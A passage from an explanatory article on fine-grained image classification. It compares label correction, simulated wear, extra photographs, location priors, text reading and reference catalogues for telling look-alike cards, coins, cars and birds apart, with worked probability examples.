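Having experts correct the labels removes a limit that changes to the network cannot. Reducing the share of swapped labels between two look-alikes from 10% to 1% raises the largest logit gap for a clear photograph from 2.2 to log(0.99/0.01), or 4.6. The work can be limited to classes with a close look-alike, because people seldom mislabel a truck as a sedan. At the dealer's price of $5 a card, having an expert check 300 cards of each printing would cost $3,000. The expert needs to see the cards themselves, because anyone labelling from a photograph that hides the mark can only guess.

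Training on worn objects helps in a different way. Consider two equally common coins, one with a mint mark and one without, and suppose the mark has worn off 40% of the marked coins. A classifier trained on new coins learns that a coin without a visible mark is certainly the unmarked type. One trained on worn coins can learn the true probability that such a coin once had a mark:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29%

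The classifier still mislabels the same coins as "unmarked", but with lower confidence, so a dealer can send those coins to an expert.

Developers can simulate wear by blurring or erasing raised details in photographs of new objects. They should treat both classes alike, or the classifier can use the damage to guess the label. The simulated wear should also be as common as real wear. If the program erased the mark from 80% of the marked coins when real wear erases it from 40%, the classifier would learn a 44% probability that a coin with no visible mark originally had one, and the dealer would pay for more checks than the coins justify.

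Erasing can also teach a network to use more than one detail. *Exploring Vision Transformers for Fine-grained Classification* (2021) uses the network's own attention to decide what to crop and erase, because random crops may remove the informative part of a picture. Hiding the region with the most attention makes the network learn other differences. This helps with birds, which often differ in several places. But if two cards differ only in one mark, hiding it leaves nothing relevant to learn, and with few photographs the network may learn coincidental differences between them instead.

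### Adding evidence

When the photograph doesn't show the deciding detail, the remedy is to get more evidence. In the earlier example, the badge was out of view in 30% of photographs of two equally common sedans, which limited any classifier to 85% accuracy. If the user adds a second photograph, and the chance of hiding the badge is independent for each, both hide it only 9% of the time:

highest possible accuracy = 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 95.5%

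A second photograph from the same spot adds almost no information, so an app should ask for a different side of the car or, better still, a close-up of the badge. In the earlier full-width photograph, the badge shrank to 5.6 pixels wide at the network's input. If it spans a quarter of the close-up's width, it is 56 pixels wide at the same input size, with about 100 times the area and no extra computation per picture. The app should keep the wide photograph too, since a close-up of a badge doesn't show what car it is on. Taking more photographs is more work for users, and some will give up if the app asks for too much.

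Wei and colleagues list the place and time of a photograph among the sources of extra information that researchers have used. If a and b are two look-alike species, and the picture's logits don't already reflect how common each one is, their local frequencies shift the gap:

new gap = gap from the picture + log(frequency of a here / frequency of b here)

When a classifier accounts for location, a species that is 20 times as common in the area as its lookalike gains 3.0 in log-odds, enough to turn a tie into 95% confidence. Lawrence and colleagues' range maps improved bird identification for this reason. The same shift makes the classifier less likely to recognize a rare visitor, which is often the bird the user most wants to identify. Location helps little in identifying a car's model year and doesn't help at all with a card's printing.

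Text on the object can narrow the candidates much further. Reading a card's name might reduce a catalogue of 40,000 entries to four printings, though those four are the ones most likely to look alike. A printed collector number can identify the right printing if it differs between them. Software that reads each character correctly 99% of the time would get a three-digit number right about 97% of the time, and checking the number against the name would catch many of the remaining errors.

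A reference catalogue, like the one used by the live-video system for trading cards, helps with classes that have too few training photographs, since adding a class may take only one good picture. In Chen and Su's comparison of methods on the 2018 iNaturalist collection, RAC, which looks up related examples while classifying, scored highest at 80.2%. The best method without a lookup scored 79.1%. The lookup can also cause errors, as it did when GPT-4o was used to identify damaged cars.

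For flat printed objects such as cards, software could compare the reference scans with each other in advance and store the position of any difference between two printings. It would then check only that patch in the user's photograph, so the rest of the card, which is the same in both printings, would no longer affect the decision. Creases and glare on that patch would still be a problem, but the software could prompt the user to photograph it again.

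Few studies measure better input and better models side by side. In Kriuk and Sobhy's tests on CUB birds, doubling the picture width added 1.7 points, while changing API-Net's backbone added 2.3. For vision-language models, enlarged tiles added 11 to 15 points on questions about small objects. A newer Gemini model gained 14 points on the length of birds' bills but lost about two on shape. These tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but they suggest that sending a better picture can help as much as waiting for a newer model.

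When a photograph doesn't show the detail that distinguishes two objects, a second photograph helps more than a better network. For the sedans, a second photograph raises the limit on accuracy by more than 10 points, while a better network can't raise it. Once the detail is clearly visible, more photographs add little, and the remaining errors depend on what the network has learned.
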